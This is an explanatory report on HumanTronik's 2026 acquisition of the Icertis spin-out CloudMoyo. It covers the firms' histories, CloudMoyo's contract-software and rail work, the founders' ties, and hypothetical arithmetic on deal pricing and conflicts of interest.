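# HumanTronik's acquisition of CloudMoyo

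## Icertis and the people behind the deal

HumanTronik, an AI startup that Monish Darda co-founded in 2026, has acquired CloudMoyo, a technology consultancy that spun out of the contract-software company Icertis in 2015. The companies announced the deal on 29 September 2026, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported it on 23 October in *Icertis veterans reunite as AI startup HumanTronik acquires tech consultancy CloudMoyo* (Bishop, 2026). The label "Icertis veterans" fits because Darda co-founded Icertis and then worked with Manish Kedia, CloudMoyo's chief executive, to separate the consultancy from it.

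When CloudMoyo (2026) announced the sale, it said the purpose was to combine "global enterprise delivery" with "deep frontier AI expertise". In the trade, "delivery" means all the work of getting software into use at a customer, from design to support. A consultancy is a firm that other organisations pay to advise on, build and run their technology. Much of that work consists of installing another company's software and connecting it to the customer's existing systems, and a firm that does this is called a systems integrator. A firm that then runs and maintains the systems for a recurring fee is selling managed services.

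HumanTronik brings an enterprise AI platform, which is software that large organisations use to build and run AI applications with their own data and systems. "Frontier" refers to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. These models don't include a customer's contracts, invoices or stock records. When an application has to answer questions about late suppliers, the platform is roughly what fetches those records and passes them to the model.

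Icertis sells contract lifecycle management (CLM) software, which organisations use to draft, approve, store and track their contracts. The case for buying it starts with how scattered contract data is. Pulse 2.0's *Icertis Acquires Dioptra To Accelerate AI First Contracting Capabilities* gives the vendor's own figure, that a company's contract data has typically been spread across 24 systems.

### One supplier contract, from draft to renewal

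Suppose a food manufacturer wants to buy cardboard boxes from a new supplier for three years. A purchasing manager opens the CLM software, picks the company's standard supply agreement and fills in the price, volumes and delivery times. The software assembles a draft from clauses that the legal department has already approved.

The supplier sends the draft back, asking for payment in 30 days instead of 60 and a lower cap on what it owes for late deliveries. Traditionally, a lawyer would read every line of the returned document. Dioptra, a legal-technology startup that Icertis bought in 2025, makes AI agents for this stage (an AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps). According to Pulse 2.0, the agents write a negotiation playbook from a company's existing agreements and do the first review of new contracts. A playbook sets out which terms the company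 prefers and how far it will compromise. Here, an agent could flag the 30-day payment term as one the manufacturer seldom accepts, and the lawyer would decide whether to accept it.

The draft then goes to the people who have to approve it, who may include the finance director if the sum is large. Both sides then sign.

Once the contract is filed, somebody has to keep track of its terms. The supplier has promised a 2% rebate on the year's orders once they pass $1 million, so if the manufacturer orders $1.2 million of boxes, the supplier owes it $24,000. The supplier also has to send a new insurance certificate every year. PuneTech's *Interview with Monish Darda, Founder of Contract Management Software Product Company ICERTIS* describes software that tracks when the parties meet their terms, checks compliance with regulations and sends renewal reminders. But the order totals are in the purchasing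 system and the invoices are in the finance system, so the CLM software can catch the rebate only after somebody has connected it to both.

CloudMoyo is a systems integrator that has sold its services to Icertis customers. Its *FastTracktoValue™ services and solutions for Icertis Contract Management (ICM)* (2020) offers them support through installation and adoption, and Icertis lists the firm as a professional services partner.

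Towards the end of the third year, the software sends the purchasing manager a reminder, say 90 days before the last date for giving notice. The manager can look up how often the boxes came late and renegotiate the price, or let the contract end and be archived. Many supply contracts renew automatically on the old terms if nobody acts, so missing the date can leave the buyer paying a bad price for another year.

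### Icertis from 2009 to 2026

Samir Bodas and Monish Darda founded Icertis in 2009, the year they met. Its headquarters are in Bellevue, Washington, near Seattle, but it has also been an Indian company from early on. PuneTech, a technology site in Pune, introduced it as a Pune firm.

Bodas himself came from Pune. He moved to the United States in 1982 to study computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and his first job was as a programmer at National Instruments, where he was employee number 42, according to GeekWire. After an MBA from Wharton in 1992, he spent seven years at Microsoft in sales and marketing. Two startups followed, Imandi and Jamcracker. In 2002 he became chief executive of Disha Technologies, which grew fivefold in two years before Aztecsoft bought it in 2004, according to The Org's *Samir Bodas*. He took charge of Aztecsoft in 2006. Both were IT services companies,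 so co-founding CloudMoyo, a consultancy in the same broad trade, was less of a departure for him than it might seem for the founder of a software company.

Satya Nadella, now Microsoft's chief executive, joined the company in the same year as Bodas and lived in the same apartment building. The two remained friends and later co-owned a cricket team. Icertis built its product on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Darda told PuneTech that it had been among the first software vendors to do so. He also doubted that anyone else had as much Azure expertise in one place, though he was a founder talking about his own company and the claim is hard to check. By then Microsoft was also an Icertis customer, as were HBO and the medical-device maker Becton Dickinson.

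A $15 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Ignition Partners prompted that interview. GeekWire dates Ignition's investment to 2016. Icertis said its customers were then managing over 2 million contracts on the platform, and it later put the figure at 10 million contracts worth more than $1 trillion. That sum is the value of the customers' business with one another and with their suppliers. Icertis earns only a subscription fee for managing the contracts.

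In 2019 Icertis became the first CLM company to reach a valuation of $1 billion, based on the price investors had most recently paid for its shares. In 2021 its valuation was reportedly as high as $5 billion. Icertis has raised a little over $500 million in total, from investors that include SoftBank's Vision Fund and the German software company SAP.

The best evidence of Icertis's size is a statement it issued in August 2025, when Bodas stepped down as chief executive to concentrate on his health. Icertis said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, was approaching $350 million, and that its users included more than a third of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest American companies by revenue). These are a private company's own figures, but they indicate that Icertis is significant in its market and that its customers are the kind of large organisation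 HumanTronik now hopes to sell to.

Bodas became executive chairman, and Anand Subbaraman, who had joined as chief operating officer in 2024, took over as the company's second chief executive. Bodas died of cancer at 61. Wharton Magazine gives the date as 29 January 2026.

In February, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Icertis was working with Goldman Sachs on a possible sale for up to $5 billion. Buyout firms had shown early interest, but Icertis had not made a final decision. A $5 billion price would be about 14 times the company's recurring revenue as of the previous August and no higher than its peak valuation in 2021. The comparison with 2021 is rough because both figures are upper limits from press reports.

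Subbaraman left in July, and GeekWire noted that the company gave no reason. His interim replacements were Rajat Bahri, the chief financial officer, and Jim Moffatt, a board member who had earlier run Deloitte's global consulting business. Icertis also made Moffatt chair of the board and began searching for a permanent successor. On 3 December 2026, Icertis (2026) named Sridhar Mullapudi as chief executive. He is the company's third permanent chief executive and the second to take the job in sixteen months.

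HumanTronik bought CloudMoyo during that search. The timing matters more for CloudMoyo than for Icertis, because CloudMoyo is a consultancy that installs Icertis's product and so has an interest in who runs and owns Icertis.

### Darda, Kedia and the other veterans

Darda brought engineering expertise to the partnership. He holds a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a master's from Florida Atlantic University, and he had been involved in several startups before he met Bodas. Sabharwal's *The Contract Management Unicorn The Cloud Technology Pioneer and Serial Entrepreneur* counts Icertis as Darda's seventh startup.

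Monish Darda's better-documented earlier roles begin with Websym Technologies, which he co-founded in 1998. He then set up and ran the Indian research and development arm of Storability, a Boston startup that made software for managing large companies' data storage and was eventually bought by Sun Microsystems. By 2009, he had done the same job at BladeLogic, which made software for managing data-centre servers and which BMC Software bought after it went public. From Startup to Exit's *Monish Darda* covers both jobs. Darda stayed on to work on BMC's plans for cloud computing, and he is co-inventor on two patents in that field.

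As chief technology officer of Icertis, he oversaw the development of the contract platform and, later, the addition of AI and blockchain features. He and Bodas also wrote down the values they wanted to run the company by, under the acronym FORTE, which stands for fairness, openness, respect, teamwork and execution. Investors and executives who knew Bodas still mentioned FORTE after his death.

The date Darda gave up the technology post is less clear. He still held it at the end of January 2026, when Icertis quoted him as "co-founder and CTO" in its statement on Bodas's death. Icertis' *Monish Darda*, an undated profile on the company's website, now gives his title as "Chief Mentor". The rest reads like an older biography with the title changed, because it credits Darda, as Chief Mentor, with having overseen the platform's development, which was the chief technology officer's work. The July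 statement on the company's leadership does not mention him.

He most likely stepped back at some point after January and kept an honorary or advisory connection. Icertis appears never to have announced the change, and no date or reason is on the public record. It is also unclear whether the title of mentor carries any duties or pay now that he has his own company. His new startup had bought a consultancy only eight months after Icertis last called him its technology chief.

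Manish Kedia worked with Darda on the 2015 spin-out and is CloudMoyo's chief executive. Kedia keeps that job under the new owner, according to Bishop. Bodas's family has sold its stake.

Other former Icertis people have started companies too. *Rivvun AI raises $7.55M to recover enterprise contract leakage* (Dina, 2026) reports that Rivvun AI, a Seattle startup founded by former senior Icertis executives, raised $7.55 million in June 2026. This was a seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable outside investment. Sitara Capital and 3one4 Capital led it jointly, and investors offered more than the company accepted.

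Rivvun is building AI agents that look for money a company loses when it pays more or receives less than its contracts specify. The box manufacturer's $24,000 rebate is a small example. The supplier owes it under the contract, but if nobody in the accounts department notices, the manufacturer pays the full invoices. CLM software can record that obligation and remind somebody about it, but Rivvun wants its agents to try to recover the money.

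The company estimates the size of the problem at $2 trillion, a figure Dina identifies as the company's own projection, not a verified total. The funding round is better evidence, but only that investors find the idea plausible. It doesn't show how much money the agents recover for paying customers, and a seed-stage startup would not normally have much of a record of that.

Still, Rivvun gives some idea of what people with an Icertis background think large companies will pay for in 2026. Its founders stayed with contracts, the subject they knew, and raised money to build a product around them. Darda and his co-founders at HumanTronik are also selling AI to large organisations, but they bought a services business to help them do it.

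## What CloudMoyo does

CloudMoyo started as the part of Icertis that did work other than contract management. On 24 April 2015, Icertis turned this cloud solutions and services business into a separate company. Icertis (2015) said the split would let it focus on contract management while CloudMoyo built "ERP-surround" cloud and data analytics systems. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software is the central system in which a large company records its finances, purchases and stock. A surround system does a job that the ERP software does badly or not at all, such as tracking a fleet of lorries.

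The new company aimed at technology, life sciences and transportation firms, and its customers already included Microsoft, Roche and Toyota. It also had products to sell from the start. Business Standard's *Icertis forms CluodMoyo to spin out cloud business* (2015) noted that Icertis had earlier developed a transport management suite. CloudMoyo's first transport and fleet products probably grew out of that suite.

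Manish Kedia became chief executive and president of CloudMoyo. The company stayed close to Icertis after the separation, since Samir Bodas chaired CloudMoyo while running Icertis and both firms worked from Bellevue and Pune. Bodas gave no financial details. By that September, when CloudMoyo was five months old, it reportedly had a staff of 200, most of whom had presumably moved over from Icertis.

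### Data and AI work on Microsoft's cloud

When CloudMoyo announced its sale to HumanTronik, it listed its Microsoft work first among the things it would bring to its new owner. Most of that work starts with data that a customer already has but can't easily use.

The food manufacturer is due a $24,000 rebate on boxes once its orders for the year pass $1 million. Suppose its purchasing system records $700,000 of those orders under one spelling of the supplier's name and $500,000 under another. Neither total reaches $1 million, so a report built on these records would show no rebate due.

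CloudMoyo's work starts with an advisory service. Its engineers find out which systems hold which records and what state they are in, plan how to connect the systems, and design a new one. They then move the data into a shared store. Some customers use Snowflake, another company's data store that can run on Azure, but CloudMoyo's recent announcements are mostly about Microsoft Fabric.

Fabric is a Microsoft service that puts the tools for collecting, storing and analysing data in one place. All of these tools read from a shared store called OneLake, which Microsoft compares to OneDrive, where Word and Excel can open the same files. Each department can keep its data in OneLake in a "lakehouse", a collection of files, folders and tables that people can search like a database. Data engineers, data scientists and business analysts get different tools, but according to Microsoft nobody has to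 copy the data from one tool to another.

The manufacturer still can't tell from any of this that the two spellings belong to one supplier. Someone has to write a rule that merges them, and someone has to decide which system is right when the purchasing and finance records disagree. The work is slow and depends on people who know the business.

An analyst can then build a report in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, that compares each supplier's orders with its rebate threshold. An AI application usually comes last. CloudMoyo (2025) offers to build custom applications on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft supplies through Azure, and to introduce Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. With such an application, a purchasing manager could ask about unpaid rebates and get an answer based on the order totals and the contract terms. If nobody had merged the two spellings, the answer would be wrong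 but look just as plausible.

One named customer for the Fabric work is MSA Professional Services, an American engineering and architecture consultancy with more than 500 staff in 18 offices. CloudMoyo (2025) announced in October that it would help MSA rebuild its analytics on Fabric. MSA hoped for lower running costs and a system that could grow with the business. The firms announced the project at its start, so there were no results to report.

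CloudMoyo also builds custom applications. The largest it has described is a program for managing sales deals, made for an unnamed Fortune 100 software company. The program had 50,000 users in more than 150 countries, according to CloudMoyo's sales sheet *Helping customers transform with resilience by innovating with apps at lightspeed* (2021).

In December 2025 CloudMoyo began reselling Microsoft licences for Azure, Microsoft 365 and Copilot, so customers can now get the software and the consulting on one bill. Reselling gives the firm a reason to recommend Microsoft's products, but this probably makes little difference to its advice, because it had already been building almost everything on them for ten years.

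In the same month, CloudMoyo received a Microsoft designation, Solutions Partner in Data & AI. On 28 July CloudMoyo (2026) announced another, Microsoft Fabric Featured Partner. AlphaBOLD, another consultancy with the Fabric title, says it had to show that it was already a Microsoft partner in Data & AI and that it had completed at least one Fabric project for a customer that Microsoft could verify. About 150 firms in the United States held the title when AlphaBOLD received it. The title is decent evidence that CloudMoyo has put Fabric into use for a customer, but it doesn't show how CloudMoyo compares with the other holders or how well its projects turned out.

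### Installing Icertis's contract software

CloudMoyo's other main line of work is CLM, and nearly all of it involves Icertis's product. In a promotional article in January, CloudMoyo (2026) called itself Icertis's first systems integrator partner, which is plausible because the firm came out of Icertis. Icertis now also lists Accenture, Deloitte, Infosys, KPMG and PwC among its partners.

Before the software is installed, CloudMoyo's *FastTracktoValue implementation for Icertis ICI* provides "readiness" consulting to prepare a customer to move its contracting onto the new platform. Someone has to establish who drafts each type of contract, who approves it and where the signed copies go. Kedia thinks the people are the hard part. In Icertis' *Tips for Nailing Your CLM Implementation from CloudMoyo*, he advises customers to settle on an objective first and get the leadership committed to it,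 because "people want change but always still resist change". Contracts pass through the legal, finance, purchasing and sales departments, and any one of them can delay a new system by continuing to use the old one.

CloudMoyo's *Taking the smart track* (2020) gives the most detailed account of the installation. It is a case study of an unnamed Class I railroad (one of the largest freight railways in North America). The railroad kept its contracts in paper folders, Excel sheets and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Employees typed invoice details into the ERP system by hand. When a dispute arose over a property boundary, staff had trouble finding the old agreements.

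CloudMoyo moved the railroad's old contracts into one store and used text recognition to make the scanned pages searchable. It turned the railroad's approval steps into workflows and added templates whose clauses reflected federal rail and safety rules. It also connected the software to the ERP system, to Salesforce for customer records, to DocuSign for signatures and to the railroad's own property system. The system warns staff about expiring leases and checks purchase orders against the agreed contracts. CloudMoyo built it on Icertis's platform and sold it under its own name, as CloudMoyo Rail Contract Management.

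The case study gives no figures for the results, only phrases such as "accelerated commerce". It is more useful as a description of the work, especially of how much of it involves connecting systems. Icertis cites research that found the average CLM installation has 15 connected systems.

Installation times are less clear. In February CloudMoyo (2026) reported that it had completed an installation for a major global retailer in 90 days, among the fastest so far, and that Icertis had given it an award for this kind of work. But the 2021 sales sheet already advertised 90-day installations. Ninety days looks like a best case that the firm has matched a few times over five years, and a customer with 15 systems to connect would probably wait longer.

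After the launch, customers can pay CloudMoyo to train users, adjust the software and keep it running. Investors Title, an insurer in North Carolina, bought this kind of support. According to *Investors Title Modernizes Digital Strategy with Icertis Contract Intelligence Implementation*, a company press release carried by Silicon UK, contracts went through faster and the insurer cut costs by 20% "by optimizing its number of users". That probably means it paid for fewer user licences, which is a real saving but doesn't require managing contracts better.

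CloudMoyo's own counts of its Icertis installations differ. The 2021 sheet lists more than 250, the Investors Title release of July 2023 lists more than 145, and a later release lists more than 160. A running total can't fall, so the 2021 figure must have counted something else, perhaps smaller jobs or separate phases of one project. The lower figures are safer. The figure of 160 comes from SalesTechStar's *Expeditors Powers Innovation with CloudMoyo and Icertis Contract Intelligence*, which also reports that CloudMoyo had more than 120 Icertis-certified staff. Expeditors, a Fortune 500 logistics company with over 340 locations, had just chosen CloudMoyo to install the software worldwide.

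### Software for railways

Rail is the only industry for which CloudMoyo has built a family of products. The main one is for crew management, which is difficult because everyone on a freight train's crew must hold the right qualifications, have had the legally required rest and be next in line under the union agreement. If a conductor calls in sick at two in the morning, somebody has to find a replacement who meets all these conditions before the train can leave.

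CloudMoyo's crew management software keeps the waiting list in order and removes anyone who is unqualified or short of rest. It then automatically calls the next person, who can accept or refuse on a phone. Yates-Roberts explains in *CloudMoyo launches new Azure-based crew management solution* that the software also calculates pay under the applicable union agreement.

The best-documented customer is Kansas City Southern (KCS), a railway with lines in the United States and Mexico. *Single Source of Truth* (Luczak, 2021) reports that CloudMoyo began building a crew system for the Mexican operation in 2017. The railway later extended it to the United States, and by September 2021 it covered about 5,500 employees and was in the final stages of delivery. KCS wanted the system partly to replace an old mainframe, on which programmers had to write new code whenever the union rules changed.

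KCS also bought CloudMoyo's software for operational testing. Railways have to check that their crews follow the operating rules, so supervisors test them. The software draws up the test plan, and the supervisor enters the results on a tablet instead of a clipboard. FreightWaves' *Kansas City Southern deploys CloudMoyo artificial intelligence platform* lists signalling, train movement, switching, and drug and alcohol tests among the things the software records.

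By November 2019, KCS was using the testing software at all its American and Mexican locations. In the joint announcement, its chief innovation officer, Brian Hancock, said the software was "already delivering a significant productivity boost" (Kansas City Southern, 2019). His statement carries some weight because he represents a customer, but he gave no figure and the quote comes from a press release. The only claims about reliability come from CloudMoyo. Rajeev Kak, then a vice president there, told Luczak that the KCS system had never gone down and that the guaranteed uptime was 99.99999%, which would allow about three seconds of failure a year.

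CloudMoyo publishes more exact figures for crew management, but they don't come from KCS and may not come from any single customer. In a case study of a rail company in Manitoba, CloudMoyo (2023) lists a 30% cut in dwell time (the time trains or crews spend waiting) and a 70% cut in manual data work as general benefits of the product. The product's page on Microsoft's marketplace repeats the 30% but puts the cut in manual data work at 80%. The figures for the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis are forecasts. When it chose the software, its chief executive expected crew processes to become over 90% more efficient, according to Corselli in *TRRA Selects CloudMoyo Crew Management*.

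The Manitoba study better explains how CloudMoyo works with a client. Canada had changed its rules on rest between shifts, and the client needed a system that could apply them. CloudMoyo held a workshop to learn the client's requirements, entered the new rules, tested the software on part of the operation and then extended it to the rest.

In April 2018 Kansas City Southern (KCS) announced that it would replace its whole operating system with CloudMoyo's over three years, including the parts that handle waybills, revenue and train planning. The public record doesn't appear to show whether KCS finished the replacement.

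KCS, CloudMoyo's best-known rail customer, has since merged with Canadian Pacific. FreightWaves' *CPKC system cutover triggers service woes in some former KCS locations* reports that in May 2025 the merged railway moved the former KCS lines in the United States onto Canadian Pacific's operating system, while its operations in Mexico kept the old KCS system. The article doesn't mention CloudMoyo, and the crew software may have stayed in use after the change. But the railway could now be using much less of CloudMoyo's software than KCS did in 2021.

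### From cloud analytics to "AI-first"

CloudMoyo has described itself in several ways since 2015. At the spin-out, Kedia called it a company "born in the Microsoft cloud". In its rail announcements of 2018 to 2020, it presented itself as a technology supplier to railways, though it may only have been fitting the wording to the audience. By 2023 it called itself a "digital engineering firm", and in January 2026 an "AI-first" consulting and managed services company.

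Some of CloudMoyo's work is new since 2015. The announcement that year left contract management to Icertis and didn't list CLM installations among CloudMoyo's services, but they are now a large part of what it sells. Fabric and Copilot didn't exist in 2015, and neither did the language models that CloudMoyo's applications now use to summarise documents and answer questions.

Other parts have changed mostly in name. In 2015 CloudMoyo already offered to "operate" the systems it built, which is roughly what it now sells as managed services. The company listed Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building predictive models, among its skills at the start, and by 2019 it was advertising AI in the software for planning railway safety tests.

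AI doesn't look like the centre of the firm in the staff figures either. In October 2025 CloudMoyo counted over 50 AI experts and more than 100 people in analytics and cloud work, while the Expeditors announcement listed more than 120 people with Icertis certificates. AI specialists are therefore the smallest of the three groups by the company's own count. The groups may overlap and the counts may come from different years, so their sum wouldn't be a reliable total. CloudMoyo doesn't give a current figure for its whole workforce in these announcements.

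CloudMoyo no longer promotes rail prominently. Its February 2026 profile names manufacturing, technology, retail, healthcare and the public sector as its industries, with rail at best among the "other" ones. In 2020 the company listed offices in Overland Park, Kansas, and Jacksonville, Florida, as well as Bellevue, but its December 2025 profile mentions only the Bellevue headquarters and the innovation centre in Pune. Its rail products are still on Microsoft's marketplace, so it has not obviously left the business.

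Kedia has been chief executive throughout. In eleven years he has built a services unit of Icertis into a firm with more than 400 projects, by its own count. Seattle Business magazine ranked it first among the region's workplaces in 2022 and 2024. Its profitability under him is not public. He has also maintained the firm's close ties to two suppliers, Microsoft and Icertis, whose products most of its consultants work with.

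CloudMoyo's latest plans are for AI agents that would track contract obligations and help with negotiations, partly through Vera, Icertis's AI product. CloudMoyo says it has its own framework for building such agents. When it set out these plans in February 2026, it named no customer that was using the agents.

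## HumanTronik and the terms of the acquisition

HumanTronik is much harder to describe than CloudMoyo, which has eleven years of press releases and case studies. HumanTronik started in 2026, and only a few lines about it have been published so far, most of them by the two companies. No customer, investor or outside analyst appears to have described it publicly.

### The founders

Bishop calls Monish Darda a co-founder, so there must be at least one other. Kabir Narang, an investor and former Icertis board member, is probably one. The evidence is NFX's *Kabir Narang*, an entry in a venture capital firm's investor directory, which is not very reliable. It marks every job Narang has had as current, including a junior post at McKinsey, and lists him as managing director of a German university that his other biographies don't mention. But its mention of HumanTronik can't have come from an old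 CV, because the company didn't exist before this year. Narang's history with Icertis also fits GeekWire's headline about Icertis veterans reuniting.

Narang has spent most of his career as an investor. According to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Kabir Narang*, he worked as a consultant in India and Washington, D.C., before joining the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. He then became a partner at Eight Roads Ventures, which invests for the fund manager Fidelity, and joined the Icertis board while there. In 2017 he moved to B Capital, which now manages more than $8 billion, and became the first chair of its growth investment committee.

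It is less clear when his connection with Icertis ended, or whether it has. Icertis' *Kabir Narang*, an undated profile, lists him as a board member and a partner at B Capital, which suggests he was still a director after leaving Eight Roads. But he had left B Capital by December 2025, so the profile is at least partly out of date and can't show whether he was a director when HumanTronik bought CloudMoyo.

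Singh (2025), in *B Capital founding partner Kabir Narang leaves to launch new investment platform*, reported Narang's departure and his plan to start an investment business in 2026. That business is presumably Compounding Capital, which he launched with his own money and intended to open to outside investors over the following year. He therefore seems to have started an investment firm and an AI company at about the same time. It is unclear how he divides his time between them. It is also unclear who runs HumanTronik day to day, since Bishop gives Darda no title except co-founder.

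Darda's AI experience is in applying models, and neither man is known for building them. Icertis credits his AI work there with helping it make Forbes magazine's list of 50 notable AI companies two years in a row. That experience is closer to what HumanTronik sells than experience in training models would be. But if HumanTronik has the "deep frontier AI expertise" in the announcement's headline, some of it probably belongs to people the company has not yet introduced publicly.

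### The product and the company

In the first line of the September announcement, CloudMoyo calls HumanTronik's product an "enterprise AI platform". This is the companies' own label. No independent account describes what the software takes in, does or produces, so one can only say what the label normally covers.

A platform of this kind usually takes in a customer's documents and database records, along with rules about which employees may see what. An AI model processes the relevant records, and the platform then returns an answer or a draft, or makes a change in another system. At the food manufacturer, it might take in the box contract and the year's orders and draft a letter claiming the $24,000 rebate. It is unclear from the label whether HumanTronik's software could do this today or whether the customer's own developers would have to build the application.

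It is also unclear which AI models the platform uses. HumanTronik probably builds on models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as most companies selling AI to businesses do. It is unlikely to train its own, because training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than a company in its first year normally has. If it does use other developers' models, its "frontier AI expertise" would lie in choosing a model for each job, giving it the right data and checking the results.

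The announcement lists two locations, Bellevue and San Francisco. CloudMoyo is headquartered in Bellevue, so HumanTronik is probably based in San Francisco. Its founders may not work there together, though, since Narang divides his time between Singapore, India and the United States.

The announcement's headline describes the combination as being for "joint customers", which could mean organisations that already buy from both companies or ones that the companies hope will do so. The first reading would be better news for HumanTronik, because some large organisations would have been using its platform within months of its founding. The headline names no such customer, and the phrase is too common in press releases to count as evidence of one.

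No reliable figure for HumanTronik's staff or funding has been found either. NFX lists Narang's usual investment as $25 million to $60 million, but that is what he invests in other people's companies, and the figure may date from his years at B Capital. There is no evidence that Compounding Capital has backed HumanTronik, though it would be natural for it to do so because its founder also co-founded HumanTronik.

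CloudMoyo, by contrast, had more than 100 people working in analytics and cloud alone in October 2025. Unless HumanTronik hired very quickly, most of the combined business's employees now come from CloudMoyo.

### What the companies announced

CloudMoyo issued the announcement on 29 September 2026, though the text presents HumanTronik as making it. An acquired firm releasing the news is a little unusual, but CloudMoyo had been publishing press releases for years and may simply have had the account with the distributor.

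The companies announced that HumanTronik "has acquired" CloudMoyo, presenting the purchase as already complete. Companies often announce a purchase when they sign the contract and complete it weeks or months later, after regulators or shareholders have approved it. Ownership of CloudMoyo could have changed hands on the day of the announcement or earlier.

Bishop reported 24 days later that Kedia was staying on as chief executive and that the Bodas family had sold its stake as part of the deal. The family presumably inherited the shares from Samir Bodas, although founders sometimes put shares in relatives' names or in a family trust much earlier. The size of the stake isn't public. The sale removed one of CloudMoyo's remaining personal links to Bodas, who had led both companies.

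CloudMoyo will probably continue for now as a separate business under its old name, since Kedia remains its chief executive. HumanTronik would have had little reason to keep a separate chief executive if it had meant to merge the firm into its own staff at once. But HumanTronik can end CloudMoyo's separate status or change its name at any time, and how long Kedia has agreed to stay is unknown.

A similar deal in India shows that a firm can keep its management and still lose its name. AIonOS, an AI company, bought a majority stake in Cloud Analogy, a consultancy that installs Salesforce's customer-management software. Singh reports in *AIonOS acquires Cloud Analogy to accelerate AI-led Salesforce CX transformation* that Cloud Analogy would run its own operations under the AIonOS brand. Its leaders stayed in their posts, with changes expected soon. It is unclear whether HumanTronik has made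 CloudMoyo any promises about its name or independence.

The headline about the Cloud Analogy deal used "acquires" for the purchase of a majority stake, so "acquired" may not mean that HumanTronik bought all of CloudMoyo. A full purchase is the more usual meaning, but HumanTronik may have bought control and left some shares with Kedia or others.

### The price and how HumanTronik paid it

Neither the headline of the announcement nor Bishop's summary of the deal includes a price, though the companies may have disclosed one elsewhere. If they didn't, that would be ordinary, since private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish what they pay for each other. AIonOS kept its price private.

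Some buyers disclose the price. Outlook Business' *Capital Numbers Infotech acquires US-based Epitome Cloud for ₹40 crore* covers the purchase, for 400 million rupees (roughly $4 million), of an American consultancy whose work, like CloudMoyo's, includes contract software. Unlike HumanTronik, as far as anyone knows, Capital Numbers is listed on an Indian stock exchange and has outside shareholders to inform. The figure can't be used to estimate CloudMoyo's price, because a consultancy's value depends mainly on its profits and how secure its contracts are, and CloudMoyo's profits aren't public.

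HumanTronik was a startup in its first year when it bought CloudMoyo, an established consultancy, so it is unlikely to have earned enough from customers to fund the purchase. It could have used money from investors or its founders, borrowed, or paid in its own shares. It could also have deferred part of the payment.

The buyer of a consultancy often postpones part of the payment, because most of what it gets is the staff and their relationships with customers, and it could lose both. It may use an earn-out, paying part of the price at the start and the rest a year or two later if revenue reaches an agreed level. Kedia's staying on would fit an earn-out, but chief executives also stay for many other reasons.

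### Selling a stake or exchanging it

Bishop reports that the Bodas family "sold" its stake, which suggests that it took cash and no longer owns part of the company. Other owners of CloudMoyo may have exchanged their shares for shares in HumanTronik. Cash and shares that are worth the same on the day of the deal can be worth very different amounts a few years later.

Suppose a buyer worth $160 million acquires a firm worth $40 million, paying $10 million from its own cash and $30 million in new shares. These figures are hypothetical and are not estimates for HumanTronik or CloudMoyo.

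Suppose the buyer has 16 million shares, each worth $10. It issues 3 million new shares to make up the $30 million, which brings the total to 19 million. The buyer has spent $10 million in cash and gained a business worth $40 million, so the combined company is worth $190 million. Each share is still worth $10, so nobody has gained or lost.

An owner of 25% of the smaller firm was entitled to a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million. If this owner sells, he or she receives the $10 million in cash, and the other owners take the new shares. If the owner exchanges the stake instead, he or she receives a million of the new shares, worth $10 million, or about 5.3% of a $190 million company.

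The difference appears once the value of the combined company changes. If the company issues no more shares, the two owners end up with these amounts:

| Later value of the combined company | Owner who sold | Owner who exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $190 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $380 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The table makes the exchange look slightly better than it is. Shares in a private company are harder to sell than shares on a stock exchange, and their value is only an estimate until somebody buys them. That estimate is especially rough for a startup. An owner who makes the exchange also gives up a quarter of a firm he or she may have known well for a much smaller part of a mostly unfamiliar one.

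An owner who sells receives only the sale price and has no share in any later success. For a family that has inherited shares in a private consultancy, selling the whole firm may be one of the few ways to turn them into cash. The Bodas family's reasons are not public, and its decision to sell does not show what it thinks of HumanTronik's prospects.

### Darda's ties and the question of a fair price

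Darda co-founded HumanTronik and helped create CloudMoyo, and he had worked for years with CloudMoyo's chief executive and its late chairman. These ties give outsiders less assurance that the price was fair than they would have if the buyer and seller had been strangers, each negotiating in its own interest.

In the same hypothetical deal, suppose the smaller firm is worth only $30 million but the buyer still pays $40 million. The combined company is then worth $180 million, or about $9.47 for each of its 19 million shares. The buyer's original owners have lost about $8.4 million in total to the smaller firm's owners.

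A founder who owns 40% of the buyer and none of the smaller firm would bear about $3.4 million of that loss, so he has a strong reason to resist overpaying. If he instead owns 10% of the buyer and half of the smaller firm, and takes new shares for that half, the overpayment costs him about $0.8 million as a shareholder in the buyer and brings him about $4 million as a seller. His incentive therefore depends on how much he owns of each company. An old friendship with the seller might also soften a negotiation, but its effect is harder to quantify.

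The price can also be too low. The smaller firm's owners then lose, and those who take cash lose most, because they don't recover any of the loss through shares in the buyer. Owners who have not worked in the firm are in the weakest position to judge the price, since the buyer's founder may know more about the firm than they do.

The public record doesn't establish whether Darda owned shares in CloudMoyo. He might have, because he co-founded Icertis, and a company that separates one of its units sometimes gives shares in the new firm to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. It can also keep the shares or give them to the people who will run the new firm. The Bodas family's stake shows that some CloudMoyo shares were in private hands, but not how Icertis divided them in 2015.

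Bishop describes Bodas as a co-founder of CloudMoyo but says Darda "helped spin out" the firm, which points slightly the other way. TechIntelPro's *CloudMoyo Wins Icertis Partnering for Scale 2026 Award* calls Kedia a co-founder too. Founders nearly always hold shares, so Kedia was very likely among the owners, and he may have taken cash, HumanTronik shares or some of each. The difference in wording is too little evidence to tell whether Darda was an owner.

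The award shows that Icertis is also part of this network. Icertis was still praising CloudMoyo as a partner in 2026, and Darda and Narang have both held positions at Icertis. If either still had duties there in September, he would have had an interest in a company whose software CloudMoyo installs. It is unknown whether Icertis itself owned any CloudMoyo shares by then.

Companies have well-established ways of handling such ties. The person with an interest on both sides first tells both boards what he owns and what he stands to receive, then stays out of the negotiation and the vote. Directors with no such interest decide. They can hire an outside valuer, who typically compares the price with the firm's profits and with what buyers have paid for similar firms. Shareholders with no stake on the other side may also vote on the deal.

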